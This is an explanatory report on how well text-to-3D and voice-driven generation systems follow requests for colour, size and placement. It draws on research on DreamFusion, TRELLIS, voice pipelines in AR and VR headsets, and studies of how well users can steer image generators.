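$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w(t)\,\big(\hat\epsilon(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

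Here $\theta$ is the set of numbers that define the 3D object, and $x$ is the rendered picture. Adding the noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$ turns $x$ into $z_t$, and $\hat\epsilon$ is Imagen's prediction of that noise for the prompt $y$. The weight $w(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over noise levels and noise samples. The last factor, $\partial x/\partial\theta$, measures how each pixel would change if the object changed.

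Suppose the prompt asks for a teal suitcase and the current one is grey. Imagen's predicted noise then includes part of the grey. The difference $\hat\epsilon-\epsilon$ contains that part, and the last factor converts it into a change to the suitcase. *Magic3D* (2022) uses the same method to make a coarse object, then refines it as a mesh with a higher-resolution image model.

If the image model tends to put the suitcase's colour on the hat, score distillation will push the 3D hat towards teal too. It also affects the shade. The prompt must have a much stronger influence than in ordinary image generation, and Poole and colleagues report that the results are often too saturated and too smooth. Changing the seed helps less than with pictures, because the 3D results hardly differ between seeds. Each attempt also took about an hour and a half on a four-chip machine.

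### Extra faces and flat squirrels

The formula scores one view at a time and never compares the front with the back. Photographs of bulldogs usually show the face, so if the prompt is still "a bulldog" when the camera is behind the dog, the image model pushes the back of the head towards a face too. A dog with several faces can therefore score well in every view. Researchers call this a Janus artifact, after the Roman god with two faces. A suitcase could similarly end up with a front on both sides.

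When the prompt didn't specify a viewpoint, Poole and colleagues' system gave a bulldog in a pirate hat multiple faces and a flat shape. They reduced the problem by adding "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the prompt, depending on the camera position.

The image model can also accept a flat surface with a squirrel painted on it, because it looks like a solid squirrel from some angles. To discourage this, the system sometimes replaces the surface colours with white, so that only shading can make the shape recognisable. This made shapes smoother, but it also carved the skull and crossbones into the pirate hat. Flat objects still appear sometimes.

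Scores based on coloured pictures can miss these errors. One common test measures how often CLIP picks the right caption for a rendering from a list. With one version of CLIP, DreamFusion scored 75.1% on coloured renderings and 42.5% on renderings without colour. Dream Fields, an earlier method that Poole and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, scored 78.6% and 1.3%. Its colours matched the captions well, but its shapes were almost unrecognisable. When the test used plain surface colours, the version of DreamFusion that produced the multi-faced dog scored highest of all the team's variants.

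### Generating the object directly

Systems on the second route learn from complete 3D objects, so their training data shows what the back of a dog looks like. They are also much faster. One of them, OpenAI's *Shap-E*, took about 13 seconds per object (Jun and Nichol, 2023).

Shap-E handles many prompts for one object with simple properties. It struggles to give different properties to different objects, and often produces the wrong number of objects when the prompt asks for more than two. Jun and Nichol put this down to a shortage of captioned 3D objects. Shap-E also receives the whole prompt as a single list of numbers from CLIP, which may contribute because the model has to learn to work out from that list which colour goes with which object.

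*Structured 3D Latents for Scalable and Versatile 3D Generation* (Xiang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) describes TRELLIS, a later system that works in two stages. It first determines which cells of a 64 × 64 × 64 grid contain part of the object's surface, then generates the details and colours in those cells. The prompt influences both stages through cross-attention, again with CLIP as the text encoder, so TRELLIS probably shares CLIP's weakness at matching adjectives to nouns.

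According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), changes to the second stage mostly affect the texture and barely alter the shape. A hat missing after the first stage is therefore unlikely to appear in the second, much as an image generator rarely adds an object once the layout has settled.

TRELLIS learned from about 500,000 objects, far fewer than the captioned pictures available to image models. With fewer examples, a direct generator has less chance to learn unusual combinations.

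### Going through a picture

In the third route, an image generator turns the words into a picture and a second model turns the picture into an object. A picture specifies many details that a caption leaves open. Xiang and colleagues tested two TRELLIS models of similar size, and the one given pictures produced objects much closer to the real test objects than the one given captions. It scored 67, against 239 for the other, on a standard measure where lower is better. Developers also seem to put more effort into this route. *Beyond Prompts* left out the newer TRELLIS.2 because that model mainly improves generation from pictures.

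When a 3D generator builds an object from a generated picture, the 3D step can't detect that the picture is wrong. If the image generator gets a request right 80% of the time and the 3D step preserves the result 90% of the time, only about 72% of the objects will match the request.

The 3D step also has to generate whatever the picture doesn't show. In one of Jun and Nichol's examples, Shap-E received a picture of a mug with no visible handle and added one on the hidden side. It also got an animal's proportions wrong. An earlier system, Point-E, made the same mistakes although it represents objects quite differently, which suggests that the training data or the input picture matters more than the 3D format. Most mugs have a handle, so adding one isn't always an error, but the user had no say in it.

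Colour has a further problem. A rendered colour $c$ depends on the surface colour $\rho$ and the light that reaches it, roughly as

$$c = \rho\,\big(\ell\max(0,\cos\alpha) + a\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the strength of the lamp, $\alpha$ is the angle between the lamp and the direction the surface faces, and $a$ is the light from all around. A 3D object should store $\rho$, so that software can add the light of whatever scene the object ends up in. The picture contains only $c$. Xiang and colleagues report that TRELLIS doesn't separate the two when it works from a picture, so shadows and highlights become part of the surface colour. This is known as baked lighting.

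Suppose one side of the teal suitcase gets half the light in the picture, which puts its pixels about 15 CIELAB units from teal. If the 3D model stores that darker shade as the surface colour and the side is again in half light in the new scene, it looks as dark as teal would in a quarter of the light. Its colour is then near #004242, about 26 units from teal. The dark patch also stays on that side when the user turns it towards the lamp.

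DreamFusion stores the surface colour separately and moves the light around during training, which helps to distinguish the surface colour from the effects of lighting. For TRELLIS, Xiang and colleagues suggest training with more varied lighting and having the model predict the material as well as the colour.

### Several objects in one piece

A prompt for a suitcase and a hat can also produce one fused lump. The image generator may already have merged them, as with the cats that grew rabbit ears. The 3D step can probably also merge objects that were separate in the picture, because the grid in TRELLIS records where there is a surface but not which object it belongs to. If the whole group is a metre wide, each of the 64 cells along the width covers about 1.6 cm, so a hat closer to the suitcase than that may join onto it. It is unclear how often this happens. A fused object would be harder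 to recolour or resize in parts.

### How people rate the results

The largest set of human ratings comes from T23D-CompBench, which Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Fine-Grained Text-to-3D Quality Assessment*. They gave 360 prompts to ten systems and got 3,600 meshes. Three people rated each mesh from 1 to 5 on twelve questions, and could turn it freely while rating. If their scores differed by two or more points, the team had the mesh rated again.

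The questions fall into four groups: agreement with the prompt, visual quality, realism and overall quality. Agreement with the prompt got the lowest scores. Within that group, people were least satisfied with how objects interacted and with properties such as material.

The table gives average scores by type of prompt for five of the ten systems.

| Prompt type | DreamFusion | 3DTopia | Hunyuan-2.0 | Rodin Gen-1.5 | Tripo AI-2.5 |
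|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 2.37 | 2.68 | 4.61 | 4.73 | 4.81 |
| Several objects | 2.72 | 1.99 | 4.26 | 4.59 | 4.33 |
| Several, with a spatial relation | 2.56 | 2.15 | 4.25 | 4.47 | 4.41 |
| Several, with another relation | 2.85 | 1.84 | 4.26 | 4.72 | 4.25 |
| Realistic | 2.59 | 2.63 | 4.53 | 4.71 | 4.68 |
| Imaginative | 2.43 | 2.17 | 4.41 | 4.63 | 4.55 |
| Shape described ("a curved brush") | 2.43 | 2.73 | 4.52 | 4.72 | 4.81 |
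| Appearance described ("a red coffee mug") | 2.16 | 2.58 | 4.62 | 4.68 | 4.75 |
| Short | 2.80 | 2.39 | 4.40 | 4.70 | 4.48 |
| Complex | 2.26 | 2.38 | 4.46 | 4.62 | 4.71 |

Eight of the ten systems did worse with several objects than with one. The exceptions were DreamFusion and Magic3D, which scored low on both. For the better systems, prompts that described appearance were hardly more difficult than prompts that described shape. But a red mug is an easy request, and a five-point scale is too coarse to show whether the mug is the right shade of red.

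Cui and colleagues don't say which questions these averages cover, so some of the differences may be due more to rough surfaces than to missed requests. A score of 4.8 doesn't mean 96% of the objects were correct.

### Newer systems

Direct generation has improved quickly. In 2024, people chose TRELLIS over six other methods in 67.1% of comparisons with text prompts. In August 2026, Tencent compared TRELLIS with three newer systems on 100 prompts (*Hunyuan3D-Buffalo 1.0*, 2026). People picked TRELLIS as the best match to the text only 14.9% of the time, and Tencent's own system 55.2% of the time. These are preferences, so they don't show how often the winner matched the whole prompt.

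Much of the gain seems to come from more data. Tencent trained versions of the model on 3, 15 and 50 million pairs of texts and objects. When people chose which version's output best matched the text, they picked the three versions 9.9%, 28.8% and 54.5% of the time, respectively.

The way Tencent made those pairs limits what the model can learn from them. An automatic system wrote prompts, turned them into pictures, and turned the pictures into objects, so any error the image and 3D models make can end up in the data. A vision-language model then described each finished object from renderings without colour, under instructions never to mention colour, material or lighting. The captions therefore fit the shapes, but they can't teach the model what "teal" means or which object should be teal.

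The data also favours ordinary requests. The system that wrote the prompts avoided having real animals do physically implausible things, and the filter marked down objects with implausible proportions. This removes many broken objects, but a model trained on the rest may be worse at making a suitcase with one enormous wheel.

Recent tests of the picture route mostly don't include typed requests. For *Seed3D 2.0* (2026), people with experience in 3D modelling compared textured objects that several systems had made from over 200 pictures. They preferred Seed3D 2.0 to Hunyuan3D-3.1 in 69.0% of comparisons and to Rodin Gen2 in 89.9%. This is good evidence about the step from picture to 3D object, but how well the object matches a typed request also depends on the image generator that makes the picture.

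### Why "small" often does nothing

All three routes generate objects in a fixed space without real units, so a thimble and a truck have to fit in the same space. DreamFusion's objects sit inside a sphere with a radius of 1.4, Shap-E uses coordinates from −1 to 1, and TRELLIS uses a cube with sides of length 1.

Developers often scale an object to a standard box, which removes its absolute size. If $p$ is a point on the object, $m$ is the object's centre and $s$ is the length of its longest side, the new position is

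$$p' = \frac{p - m}{s}$$

Making an object ten times as large multiplies $p$, $m$ and $s$ by ten, so $p'$ stays the same. A 60 cm suitcase and a 6 m suitcase become identical. A model that learns only from objects rescaled this way can't connect "small" with a length, though it may still connect the word with a look, such as the proportions of a cabin bag.

The formula preserves relative size if the suitcase and hat are parts of one object, because it divides both by the same $s$, but not if the user generates them separately. Suppose the suitcase should be 60 cm long and the hat 40 cm. Each is scaled to fill its own box, so they come out equally long, and the hat is 1.5 times too large relative to the suitcase. This resembles the mean regression in pictures, but here the cause is the separate scaling.

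Generating a picture first and converting it to 3D doesn't recover the object's size, because a small object close up can look the same in a picture as a large one far away. Evaluations often leave out absolute size too. Cui and colleagues normalised every mesh before people rated it. *Sprint3D* (2026) scales each mesh by its own bounding box before comparing shapes, so a suitcase of the wrong absolute size loses no points.

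### Sizes in a scene

Size starts to matter again when a system places the object in a scene. Several systems use language models to choose which objects a room should contain and where they should go. In *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, Lam, Li and Lyu (2026) examine six scene generators, including Holodeck and LayoutVLM. All six produce a list of objects with a mesh, a position, an orientation and a box for each. A system can therefore apply the word "small" by shrinking the suitcase's box without changing its mesh.

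Whether the language model chooses sensible boxes is a separate question, and the usual automatic scores are poor at answering it. Lam and colleagues took 300 finished scenes and changed only how they photographed and captioned them for 19 automatic scorers. They compared two kinds of variation:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of a scene's score across settings}}{\text{variance of the average scores across generators}}$$

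For every scorer, at least one setting gave a $\rho$ above 1, so changing the setting moved the scores more than changing the generator did. The highest value for one common version of CLIP was 13.9. The generator in first place changed for 18 of the 19 scorers, although none of the reversals remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the huge number of comparisons. The rankings are therefore uncertain, but not necessarily wrong.

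The team also moved and turned every object in each scene at random. A useful scorer should nearly always rate the original higher, unless the original was badly arranged. The best scorer did so only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test didn't change the objects' sizes, but a scorer that often fails to detect a scrambled room will probably also miss a hat that is 1.5 times too large.

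A direct check should work better for sizes. The scene already lists a box for every object, so software can compare the hat's box with the suitcase's without estimating distances from a picture.

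## What does speaking the request add to the problem?

A spoken request can go wrong before it reaches the generator. Software has to record the user's voice, turn it into text and usually tidy up the text. Many voice systems run in augmented reality headsets, which add virtual objects to the user's view of a real room, or virtual reality headsets, which replace that view. These systems also have to place the finished object in the scene.

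### From voice to object

Xiu, Chilukuri and colleagues (2025) built a typical pipeline for *Say It, See It*. A headset records the user and sends the sound to a nearby computer, where the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes it. A small language model, Mistral-7B, then cleans up the text, so that "Um, I think, please generate a red apple for me" becomes "red apple". A 3D generator makes the object from those words, either directly or by first making a picture, and the headset shows it in the room.

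Suppose a user says, "Put a small teal suitcase on the table and, um, an orange hat about this big," while holding their hands apart. The table gives an example error for each stage.

| Stage | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Recording | The microphone picks up "about this big" but not the hands that show the size |
| Transcription | "Teal suitcase" becomes "steel suitcase" |
| Clean-up | "Small" disappears along with "um" |
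| Generation | The hat comes out teal |
| Placement | The suitcase lands on the floor |

Numbers can change too, for example when "fifteen" becomes "fifty". The change from "teal suitcase" to "steel suitcase" is especially hard to catch because both phrases make sense. A good generator will draw a convincing grey suitcase, and a grader that compares it with the transcript will give it full marks. The user, who asked for teal, may well blame the generator for the transcription error.

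Recording can also end too soon. *Dreamcrafter*, a virtual reality editor by Vachha, Kang and colleagues (2025), recorded for only five seconds, and one participant wanted more time to describe the details. *sMoRe* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treated 0.3 seconds of silence as the end of a sentence, so a user who paused to think of the right colour might split the request in two.

In the clean-up stage, Xiu and colleagues tell the language model to "only leave the object and the descriptive words". That works for a red apple, but it is less clear what happens to a second object or a correction such as "teal, no, navy". *Large Language Model-assisted Speech and Pointing Benefits Multiple 3D Object Selection* (Chen, Grubert and Kristensson, 2024) reports a case in which detail was lost. The system's only deselect command applied to everything, so "Deselect the red sphere" deselected every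 object.

Some systems add a translation step. *Generative AI Framework for 3D Object Generation in Augmented Reality* (Behravan, 2025) describes Matrix, a system that translates all speech into English before further processing. This lets people speak other languages, but translation can change a word's meaning, as with the Russian word that became "date".

To place an object, sMoRe uses a language model to split the request into the object's name, properties and location. It then sets the object's dimensions from the user's description or a typical real-world size, so a word like "small" can affect the size at this stage. Next, it tries random points on suitable surfaces until one fits the description. If 10,000 attempts fail, it puts the object on the floor in front of the user.

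The rule for "left of" checks whether the new object lies in the negative direction along one axis of the scene. If that axis is fixed to the room, as the rule suggests, an object placed "left of the lamp" will be on the right for someone who sees the lamp from the other side.

### What *Say It, See It* measured

Xiu and colleagues had 11 people try four pipelines in augmented reality. Each person requested an apple, a wooden chair with a back, and a horse statue made of white stone. The best pipeline made a picture with FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, and turned it into an object with TRELLIS. Over all three objects, it averaged 4.03 out of 5 for matching what participants intended or imagined. The paper's abstract presents 4.82 as an average, but that score applies only to the statue.

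These scores don't show how well the pipeline handles speech. Xiu and colleagues wanted to compare the generators, so they excluded recognition errors by making sure that every transcript matched the set prompt exactly. The participants also didn't choose what to ask for, so "intent" here means how they pictured the apple, chair or statue in the prompt they were given.

The table shows how satisfied participants were with each object, out of 5, and the average wait from the end of the request until the object appeared.

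| Pipeline | Apple | Chair | Statue | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shap-E | 3.45 | 2.82 | 1.36 | 19 seconds |
| FLUX.1 schnell, then TripoSR | 2.09 | 3.45 | 3.82 | 34 seconds |
| TRELLIS from text | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.64 | 46 seconds |
| FLUX.1 schnell, then TRELLIS | 3.00 | 4.09 | 4.55 | 58 seconds |

The best pipeline did worst on the apple, the simplest request. Its apple looked good from the front, but the back, which the picture didn't show, had no colour. With only 11 participants, small differences between pipelines mean little, but the drop from 4.55 to 1.36 on the statue is too large to dismiss.

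Participants generally accepted a wait of about a minute if the object looked right. A misheard word makes that wait more annoying, because the user may not notice the mistake until the object appears, and then has to start again.

### How often does recognition fail?

Behravan tested Matrix with 35 people and reports that it converted speech to text with 91% accuracy. Behravan also compared the finished objects with the original spoken commands and reports an 87% match.

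It isn't clear whether the 91% counts whole commands or single words, and this matters a lot. If it counts commands, about one in eleven contains an error. If it counts words, longer requests will often go wrong. "A small teal suitcase beside a large orange hat" has seven words that matter, leaving out "a". If each word comes through correctly 91% of the time, independently of the others, all seven do so only

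$$0.91^7 \approx 52\%$$

of the time, or somewhat more often if errors come in groups. Behravan doesn't break the result down by accent or type of word, so it can't show whether colours, sizes and numbers are harder to recognise than other words.

Other studies report complaints instead of error rates:

| System | Participants | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamcrafter | 7 | Inaccurate recognition was a major burden for three people |
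| sMoRe | 6 | One person found the conversion to text "too sensitive"; another said spoken locations weren't accurate enough |
| AssistVR, the selection system by Chen and colleagues | 24 | Seven people said recognition sometimes failed; four said it had trouble with accents |

These samples are small, and people who had problems may not have mentioned them. Still, recognition errors were common enough to bother users in all three studies. Dreamcrafter users also had to repeat or refine their requests, though Vachha and colleagues attribute this to unexpected or poor pictures from the image models, not to misheard words. In sMoRe, a third participant found it hard to place objects, especially those without a firm structure.

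A simple safeguard is to show the user the text before generating anything. sMoRe displays the recognised sentence with a button that starts generation, so the user can catch "steel" before waiting for the result. Matrix shows a menu of the objects it has detected for the user to confirm. In Behravan's example, the menu lists names such as "Apple" without colours or sizes, so the user could catch a wrong object but not a wrong colour.

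### Which colours and shapes can people name?

Even if speech recognition were perfect, users would still have to find the right words. Before testing AssistVR, Chen and colleagues surveyed 21 people to find out which shapes and surfaces were easy to identify.

| | Easy to identify | Harder to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Cube, sphere, cylinder, pyramid | Barrel, cross, pyramid cuboid, truncated cylinder |
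| Colours and patterns | Purple, blue, green, red | Purple, white, yellow and blue patterns |

The survey suggests that plain colours and basic shapes are fairly safe choices for spoken requests. It doesn't show how reliably people can tell teal from turquoise, because the harder surfaces were all patterns.

In the main study, people took an average of 16.5 seconds to find and select objects in scenes with only easy shapes and colours, and 23.4 seconds in scenes with only hard ones. The extra time may not come from the difficulty of naming things, because these averages include a comparison method that used a miniature map and no speech, and the harder scenes didn't slow people down significantly more with speech than with the map. Chen and colleagues had also told participants all the names beforehand. Four people still had trouble remembering them, and someone who has never heard of a truncated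 cylinder would probably struggle more.

### Pointing and sketching

Pointing can supply information that a spoken request leaves out. In Dreamcrafter, a user can point at a chair and say, "Make this chair chrome and futuristic," so the system doesn't have to work out which chair "this" refers to.

AssistVR lets users select objects by voice, then add or remove individual ones by pointing a controller. With one target, people took an average of 14.5 seconds to find and select it using AssistVR and 9.3 seconds using the map. With four targets, they took 19.8 seconds using AssistVR and 35.9 using the map. Speech is useful because one command, such as "Select all purple spheres", can select a whole group, while pointing is better for picking out one visible object.

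People can also use their hands to show a size that is hard to put into words. Dreamcrafter lets users resize an object with the controllers, or build a rough version from spheres, cubes and cylinders and then describe aloud how the finished object should look. It doesn't interpret a gesture made while saying "this big". The seven participants created 37 objects by speaking alone and only 10 by building a rough version first, and four of them used both methods. Speaking was easier, but several people felt that building gave them more control.

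*Mixing Modalities of 3D Sketching and Speech for Interactive Model Retrieval* (Giunchi, Sztrajman and colleagues, 2021) compared voice and sketching more directly. Ten people in virtual reality tried to find particular chairs in a collection of 16,200, which had 45 shapes, each with up to four separately coloured parts. Each person made nine searches with voice, nine with 3D sketches and nine with both, and had 90 seconds per search. The table gives success rates in percent.

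| Method | Exact chair | Right shape, any colours |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 32 | 36 |
| Sketch | 0 | 9 |
| Both | 42 | 42 |

Sketching alone failed completely, partly because the system often matched the colours in a sketch to the wrong parts of the chair, even though the user had drawn each colour in the right place. Image generators make similar attribute binding errors. Giunchi and colleagues had designed the collection to be difficult for sketches, so the result doesn't mean that sketches are useless in general.

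Using sketching and voice together looked better than voice alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some people sketched the shape, which is hard to describe, then used voice for the colours. Once they had found the right shape, they needed at most two spoken requests to get all the colours right.

This study also avoided most recognition errors. A hidden researcher listened to the requests and entered the descriptions, because speech recognition software had sometimes been very inaccurate in earlier tests. Participants could also see a list of suitable words. Even with this reliable listener, people found the exact chair only about a third of the time. A generator might do better or worse, since it has to make a new chair instead of finding an existing one.

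### Previews

A system can also show its interpretation of a request before making a change. Chen, Gomaa and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all three researchers behind AssistVR, tested this with 24 people in virtual reality. Participants used spoken commands to change a white shape until it matched a green one. Four settings controlled each shape, but participants didn't know what the settings were.

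One of the shapes was a ring, which shows why even "make it bigger" can be unclear. If $R$ is the distance from the ring's centre to the middle of its tube and $r$ is the radius of the tube, the ring's outer width and the width of its hole are roughly

$$\text{outer width} = 2(R+r), \qquad \text{hole} = 2(R-r)$$

Suppose $R$ is 0.3 and $r$ is 0.1, and the user asks for a ring that is 50% bigger.

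| What the system enlarges | Outer width | Hole |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $R$ only | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| $r$ only | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.6 |

All three changes make the ring bigger, but enlarging only the tube makes the hole smaller. A picture shows the difference immediately.

Each participant tried three versions of the system. One applied its best guess straight away. Another asked a question, such as whether the user meant the major or minor radius, when a command was very ambiguous. The third also offered a few possible changes, each with a small picture and a short description. When the user hovered over an option, a purple preview appeared over the original object. The researchers call this a spatially anchored preview.

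To measure progress, Chen and colleagues compared the four settings with those of the target:

$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{|p_i - p_i^*|}{\text{range}_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the current value of a setting, $p_i^*$ is its target value, and $\text{range}_i$ is the difference between its highest and lowest allowed values. A perfect match scores 1. They also measured how much the score fluctuated between edits, where a lower figure means steadier progress.

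| | No help | Questions | Questions and previews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of conversation | 12.3 | 14.3 | 8.2 |
| Size of jumps in closeness (× 1,000) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

With previews, people needed a third fewer rounds than with no help. Questions alone made progress steadier but didn't reduce the number of rounds. Technical terms in the questions confused some participants, and someone who doesn't know what a minor radius is can't answer a question about it. Fifteen people found previews more helpful, six preferred questions and three found both equally helpful.

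Previews didn't significantly improve the best match people achieved within the four-minute limit. But the study was too small to establish that the results were equally good, which Chen and colleagues estimate would take 56 to 72 participants. They also didn't test previews without questions, so it's unclear whether the questions helped once people could see the options.

Generated objects are harder to preview. In this study, four numbers defined each shape, so the system could show exactly what a change would do. Dreamcrafter instead took 10 to 15 seconds to make flat pictures of what the finished object might look like. Participants found them useful for arranging a scene, but their median confidence about how the final scene would look was only 3 out of 5. One participant noted that the pictures didn't show how large an object would be. Vachha and colleagues later added a rough 3D preview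 that users can place and resize, but the seven participants did not try it.

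## What does the mismatch cost the user in control?

Suppose a user has a picture of a small teal suitcase beside a large orange hat and changes "teal" to "navy" in the prompt. With full control, they would get the same picture with a navy suitcase. Control here means how reliably a change in the request produces the intended change in the output and no other change.

Researchers can test this by changing one word in the prompt and checking both what should change and what shouldn't. Suppose the suitcase turns navy 80% of the time, and each of the prompt's other six atoms comes out right 95% of the time. If these chances are independent, the edit works only $0.8 \times 0.95^6 \approx 59\%$ of the time. Kamath and colleagues similarly note that users can steer a model better if it can draw both "a brown dog and a black cat" and the same animals with their colours swapped.

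### Where users get stuck

The design researcher Donald Norman described two "gulfs" between people and machines. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) added a third for systems that people instruct in ordinary language.

| Gulf | What the user has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | How to make the system do something | There is a text box but no colour picker |
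| Envisioning | What to ask for, how to word it and what to expect | Will "#008080" work better than "teal"? |
| Evaluation | What the system did and whether it meets the goal | Is the hat really larger, or just closer? |

A text box narrows the gulf of execution because users only have to say what they want. But Subramonyam and colleagues argue that a text box can also widen the gulf of evaluation, because the same words can produce different results. They divide the problem of envisioning into three gaps: not knowing how to set a goal the system can achieve (capability), how to instruct the system (instruction), or what the result should be like (intentionality).

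*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* took the same three gaps from work on language models and used them to survey people who were making images. With ordinary prompting, people rated the system 5.1 out of 7 on instruction, 4.5 on capability and 3.9 on intentionality, where higher scores mean smaller gaps. The instruction gap, which is the difficulty of finding words, was therefore the smallest of the three.

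### The cost of trying again

The easiest response to a wrong picture is to run the same prompt again. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of attempts and the number $n$ needed for a 95% chance of success are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{p}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

with $n$ rounded up. At 35.8%, the best rate that human graders found on GenEval 2, a user needs 2.8 attempts on average and 7 for a 95% chance. If each picture takes 30 to 60 seconds, seven attempts take at most 7 minutes. For 3D worlds, *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026) reports 8 to 16 minutes per attempt, so seven would take one to two hours.

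These figures are too optimistic, because 35.8% is an average over easy and hard prompts. If prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the share of $N$ prompts that users solve within $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose half the prompts succeed 70% of the time and the other half 1.6% of the time. The average is still 35.8%, but seven attempts at each prompt now solve only 55% of them: nearly all the easy ones and about a tenth of the hard ones.

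Real models show the same pattern. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) generated 128 pictures for each of 100 prompts about relations between objects. The table compares the percentage of prompts solved with the percentage expected if every prompt had the same 16% chance.

| Attempts | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 16 | 48 | 72 | 89 |
| Expected with equal chances | 16 | 75 | 99.6 | 100 |

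After extra training that rewarded correct pictures, the same model got 94% of these prompts right on the first attempt, a higher share than the original model managed with 128 attempts.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) retested the original model on 20 prompts that only a trained model had solved within 128 attempts. Given 1,024 attempts, the original model solved ten. Eight of the other ten asked for a position and unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. The automatic judges missed some correct pictures, so the original model may have solved a few more, but no ordinary user would look through a thousand pictures to find one.

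Commercial products can also repeat their mistakes. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) checked sets of four pictures of architectural styles and features. All four pictures were right in 31% of sets, all four were wrong in 42%, and the other 27% were mixed. If the mixed sets were half right on average, about 45% of all the pictures were right. If errors were independent and every prompt had that same chance of success, only about 4% of sets would be entirely right and 9% entirely wrong.

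Changing the seed may also alter the picture less in recent models. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) report in *Breaking the Lock-in* that these models often make very similar pictures from the same prompt. They trace this to the average level of the network's internal signals across the picture. Early in generation, they say, this average becomes nearly the same for every seed, which limits later variation.

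Retrying still has some value. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) cites evidence that a substantial share of errors in number, position and attribute binding depends on the seed. It makes sense to retry a few times and then change the request. In the example with easy and hard prompts, a prompt that fails three times in a row has a 97% chance of being hard.

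### Can people steer a model towards a known picture?

Rewording the prompt should give users more control than changing the seed. Researchers measure how much more by showing people a target picture and asking them to reproduce it. The three largest experiments used models released by 2024, so their exact figures may not apply to current products.

Vodrahalli and Zou (2023), in *ArtWhisperer*, turned the task into an online game with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Players entered 51,026 prompts for 191 target images, an average of 9.3 per target, and saw a similarity score after each one. The game kept the seed fixed, so any change in the picture came from the wording. Average scores rose from 51.9 to 70.3 out of 100 over a session, but a new prompt raised the score just 48.6% of the time. It left the score about the same 10.2% of the time and lowered it 41% of the time.

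Vodrahalli and Zou also estimated how many prompts a player needs to reach a score above 80. They divided the scores into five bands and counted how often players moved from one band to another. If $P_{ij}$ is the chance of moving from band $i$ to band $j$, the expected number of further prompts is

$$t_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\,t_j$$

with $t = 0$ for the top band. With only two bands, success and failure, this gives the same $1/p$ as before. The five-band version also allows for partial progress. The score itself is only a rough guide, since its correlation with people's own ratings was 0.58.

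*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when users get a better model. In December 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts. Each person had at least ten attempts to copy one of 15 images, and the top fifth earned a bonus. The researchers later ran the same prompts through both models to separate the effect of the model from that of the wording. The table shows the gain in similarity to the target over the images that DALL·E 2 users made with DALL·E 2.

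| Who wrote the prompts | Model that drew them | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 users | DALL·E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL·E 3 users | DALL·E 2 | 0.0020 (could be chance) |
| DALL·E 3 users | DALL·E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL·E 3 users with hidden rewriting | DALL·E 3 with rewriting | 0.0069 |

The better model produced 51% of the full gain with the prompts unchanged. Nearly all the rest came from people adapting their prompts, which were 24% longer on average than those of DALL·E 2 users. The full gain was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the estimate for adaptation is less certain than the one for the model.

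Hidden prompt rewriting by GPT-4 removed 58% of the gain. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, so a user who edited one word could get several other changes too. People in this task were copying a specific picture, so any addition counted against them. Rewriting may do less harm, or even help, when the user has only a rough idea of what they want.

In both experiments, a poor copy could mean that the model wasn't able to draw the target. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate this problem from poor control. If $r$ is how much the user values the picture they got, $r_S$ the value of the best picture the model can make, and $r_X$ the value of the best possible picture, then

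$$r_X - r = \underbrace{(r_X - r_S)}_{\text{limits of the model}} + \underbrace{(r_S - r)}_{\text{limits of steering}}$$

Each model generated its own target images, which removed the first part. The test covered ten models, including DALL·E 3 and FLUX.1 dev, and 554 targets, with five attempts at each target.

Other people rated 60% of the copies unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Letting users choose the seed made no significant difference. Vafa and colleagues also had a language model reword each user's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the pictures. With the same number of attempts, the best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that users did. About half of users' apparent learning may therefore come from having several chances.

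Poor descriptions don't fully explain these results. In 54% of cases, judges thought the user's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model produced. In those cases, the user had described the target reasonably well, but the model had drawn something else.

### How long do people keep trying?

People working on their own ideas also need several rounds. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation* gave 128 people up to 15 minutes to make a design of their choice with FLUX.1. Those who wrote their own prompts generated 8.1 images on average, while those who answered questions with picture options generated 4.9. One person in the first group was "only about 65 percent satisfied" because the system didn't allow finer adjustments. Others said that images showed the wrong number of people or didn't follow their instructions.

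In *Brief2Design* (2026), 12 people did graphic design tasks. With an ordinary prompting tool, they made an average of 4.8 images when the brief left little freedom and 5.4 when it left more. Each image took two to three minutes of work, so users probably spent most of their time thinking and rewording, not waiting for the generator. Interface designers in *Beyond Automation* (2025) also complained about time-consuming back and forth over prompts.

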